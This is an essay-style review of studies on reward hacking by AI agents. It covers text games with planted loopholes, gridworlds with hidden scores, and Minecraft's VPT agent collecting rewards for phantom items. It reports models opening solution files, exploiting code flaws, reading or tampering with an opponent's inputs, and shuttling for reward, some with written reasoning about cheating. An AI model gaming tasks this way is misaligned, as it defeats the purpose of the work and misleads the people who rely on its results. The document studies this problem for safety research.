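In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted loopholes in 21 text games, including word puzzles, sudoku, auctions and negotiations. They gave each player access to a small set of files, and software recorded each time a player used one of four kinds of loophole. Twelve models each played five runs of every game, with three games per run. A run counted as a hack if the model used a loophole at least once.

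| Loophole | Average hack rate | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|
| A file containing the solution | 12.7% | 0% to 56.3% |
| A flaw in the game's code | 34.8% | 8% to 50% |
| A file with the opponent's private instructions | 17.5% | 0% to 60% |
| A way to insert text into what the opponent reads | 3.8% | 0% to 31.4% |

Averaged over the four kinds, the rate was 17.2%, from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. But restraint about one loophole did not carry over to the next. GPT-5.4 never opened the solution file, yet it exploited flawed code in 28% of runs. GLM-5.1 read its opponent's instructions in 60% of runs but tampered with what the opponent saw in only 5.7%. A model that had a general sense of fair play should be more consistent than this. (The figures for flawed code come from about 25 runs per model, so small differences between models mean little.)

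Skill at honest play explains little of the difference in how often models hack. Claude Sonnet 4.6 won 58.3% of its games without hacking, the largest share of any model, and Gemma 4 31B won 39.6%, the smallest, but both hacked in about 9% of runs.

The game's difficulty mattered more. Five of the models played three puzzles at five levels of difficulty, for example with fewer guesses or more disks to move. Most models hacked more as the puzzles got harder, and less when the researchers hid the solution deeper among the files. Explicitly forbidding hacks also reduced them but did not eliminate them. Threatening a model with replacement if it lost made little difference, though Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro hacked less under that threat.

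Some of this may not be cheating. The standard prompt told the models about the files and did not forbid reading them, and opening the solution file counted as a hack even if the model was only curious. A person who found the answer next to a crossword might look too. In some runs, however, the models' written reasoning makes the cheating clear. One model wrote that it could cheat by ignoring the rules for a while. In another run, Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected a flaw in the code because using it would break the rules, then went looking for where the game stored the answer.

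### Does one hack lead to more?

Roth and colleagues also had models play ten word puzzles in a row with full memory of the earlier games. They ran 20 such series for each of three models. Two other models never hacked in this setting. The three models often played several games before their first hack but hacked in almost every game after it, so the researchers call hacking "addictive".

The repetition makes it unlikely that the later hacks were accidents, but it doesn't show that the first one weakened the model's restraint. Once a model has found the solution file, it can use what it found to look for such a file again in roughly the same place, so the next hack takes much less effort. The same models hacked more readily when the file was easier to find, which fits this simpler explanation.

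To separate the two, researchers could replace the loophole with a different kind after the first hack. If the model then exploited the new one sooner than a model that had never hacked, the first hack would have changed more than its knowledge. Another group of models could read a log in which another player had found the file. If they went on to hack as often as models that had found it themselves, knowing about the loophole would be enough to explain the hacking.

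### Gridworlds with two scores

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, adapted the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small safety tests from 2017, for language models. The player moves around a grid of text symbols and receives a reward. In some grids, a second, hidden score measures whether the player did what the designers wanted. Four models played 100 games of each test without training. The prompts described the grid, the player's symbol and the possible moves, but not the goal.

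| Grid | The intended behaviour | The loophole |
|---|---|---|
| Boat Race | Complete laps of a track | Step back and forth over one rewarded square |
| Absent Supervisor | Avoid a forbidden shortcut | Nobody punishes the shortcut when the supervisor is away |
| Tomato Watering | Water the plants | Make every plant look watered |

In Tomato Watering, GPT-5-mini earned a reward of 13.26 but a hidden score of 3.41. As with the hallucinated Oracle, the player changes only its own observations. In Absent Supervisor, all four models earned rewards much higher than their hidden scores, and they took the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there. They had no stated goal, so they may not have realised that the shortcut was forbidden.

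In Boat Race, GPT-5-mini ended up shuttling between two squares, even after noting in its reasoning that it was going back and forth. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a reasoning model, worked out that it should go round the track and completed laps. It also earned more reward than GPT-5-mini (24.07 against 9.43), so shuttling was a poor strategy even by the flawed reward measure. When Çağatan and Zhao told the non-reasoning version of Qwen3 to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96. A good part of its failure had therefore come from not knowing the task, though it still did worse than the reasoning model, which had worked out the task without being told.

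A model can also behave well because it misunderstands the game. In another grid, one square may switch the player off, and a safe player should not avoid it. Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a nearly perfect hidden score because it mistook the square for an item to collect and walked into it.

Çağatan and Zhao then trained four smaller Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the visible reward. Before training, the models did badly on both the visible reward and the hidden score. Afterwards, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models earned a visible reward of about 22 in Boat Race by going back and forth, but their hidden score was near 0, while completing laps as intended would have earned about 50. The researchers tried crediting individual steps, asking the models to explore, showing them more of their own history, and rewarding more random choices, but none of these fixed the problem.

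They blame the models' initial competence, arguing that a language model can read the grid and head for the nearest reward at once, so it settles on a shortcut before trying anything better. This is plausible, but hard to reconcile with how badly the same models played before training. Training an agent with no language prior on the same grids would test this explanation. If that agent got stuck in the same loop, the flawed reward would be enough to explain the behavior.

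### Phantom crafting

A prior can also come from watching people play. Dharna and colleagues describe how OpenAI researchers built VPT, a 2022 agent for the building game Minecraft. The researchers first recorded a small amount of human play with the key presses and mouse movements. They used these recordings to train a network to infer the action taken between one video frame and the next. The network then labelled a huge collection of online Minecraft videos with the actions it inferred, and VPT learned to imitate the people in them. Finally, the researchers trained VPT with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for obtaining items on the way to a goal such as a diamond.

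The imitation gave VPT useful habits, such as not leaving behind tools it would need later. But a display glitch in Minecraft can show an item in the player's inventory that the player hasn't made. The phantom item is useless, but it still triggered the reward for a real one. VPT learned to collect rewards for phantom crafting tables. Without a real table, it couldn't make a wooden pickaxe, one of the simplest tools in the game, and its progress stopped there.

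The trap did not catch a second version of the agent, which had learned only from the first few minutes of human games, when people nearly always make a table and simple tools. The researchers suspect that stronger habits for these first steps let it reach the larger rewards that need real tools.

Some invented numbers show why that would help. Suppose either kind of table earns 1, and the agent always succeeds with the phantom but makes a real table only half the time. A real table also gives it a chance q of making a pickaxe worth 4. The average rewards are

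phantom: 1

real: 0.5 × (1 + 4q)

The real table gives more reward than the phantom only if q is above 0.25. An agent that rarely reaches the pickaxe therefore learns to prefer the phantom, while one that often reaches it learns to ignore the phantom. The second agent is skilled enough to get more reward by playing properly, so it doesn't need a sense of fairness to avoid the exploit.

### Does common sense curb exploits or sharpen them?

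Dharna and colleagues argue that common sense learned from human writing or human play does not curb exploits and often gives the learning algorithm more tools for finding them. They do not expect a model to leave loopholes alone because it understands why people set a task. The Oracle case is their best evidence, because earlier algorithms had not found the trick. VPT supports them less clearly, because its general prior did not prevent phantom crafting but a prior more focused on the basics did.

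Several results suggest that language-model priors help keep players from using exploits. Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps without being asked to, and every tested model hacked less when told not to. In most runs with planted loopholes, the models did not use them, though in some of those runs they may not have found them.

The two views conflict less once we separate finding a loophole from having a reason to use it. Skill makes loopholes easier to find, as the Oracle agent showed. It also makes honest play more rewarding, which is why the models hacked less on easy puzzles and the second Minecraft agent made real tables. Which effect is stronger depends on the task. The danger is greatest when a player can exploit a loophole but can't solve the task honestly.

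None of this evidence shows whether a model's restraint would survive training on a flawed reward. The Qwen2.5 models are unsuitable for testing this because they played too badly before training to show any restraint. Qwen3-235B-Thinking is a better candidate because it already completes laps in Boat Race. Researchers could train it on a version in which going back and forth earns clearly more than completing a lap, and measure how long it keeps completing laps.
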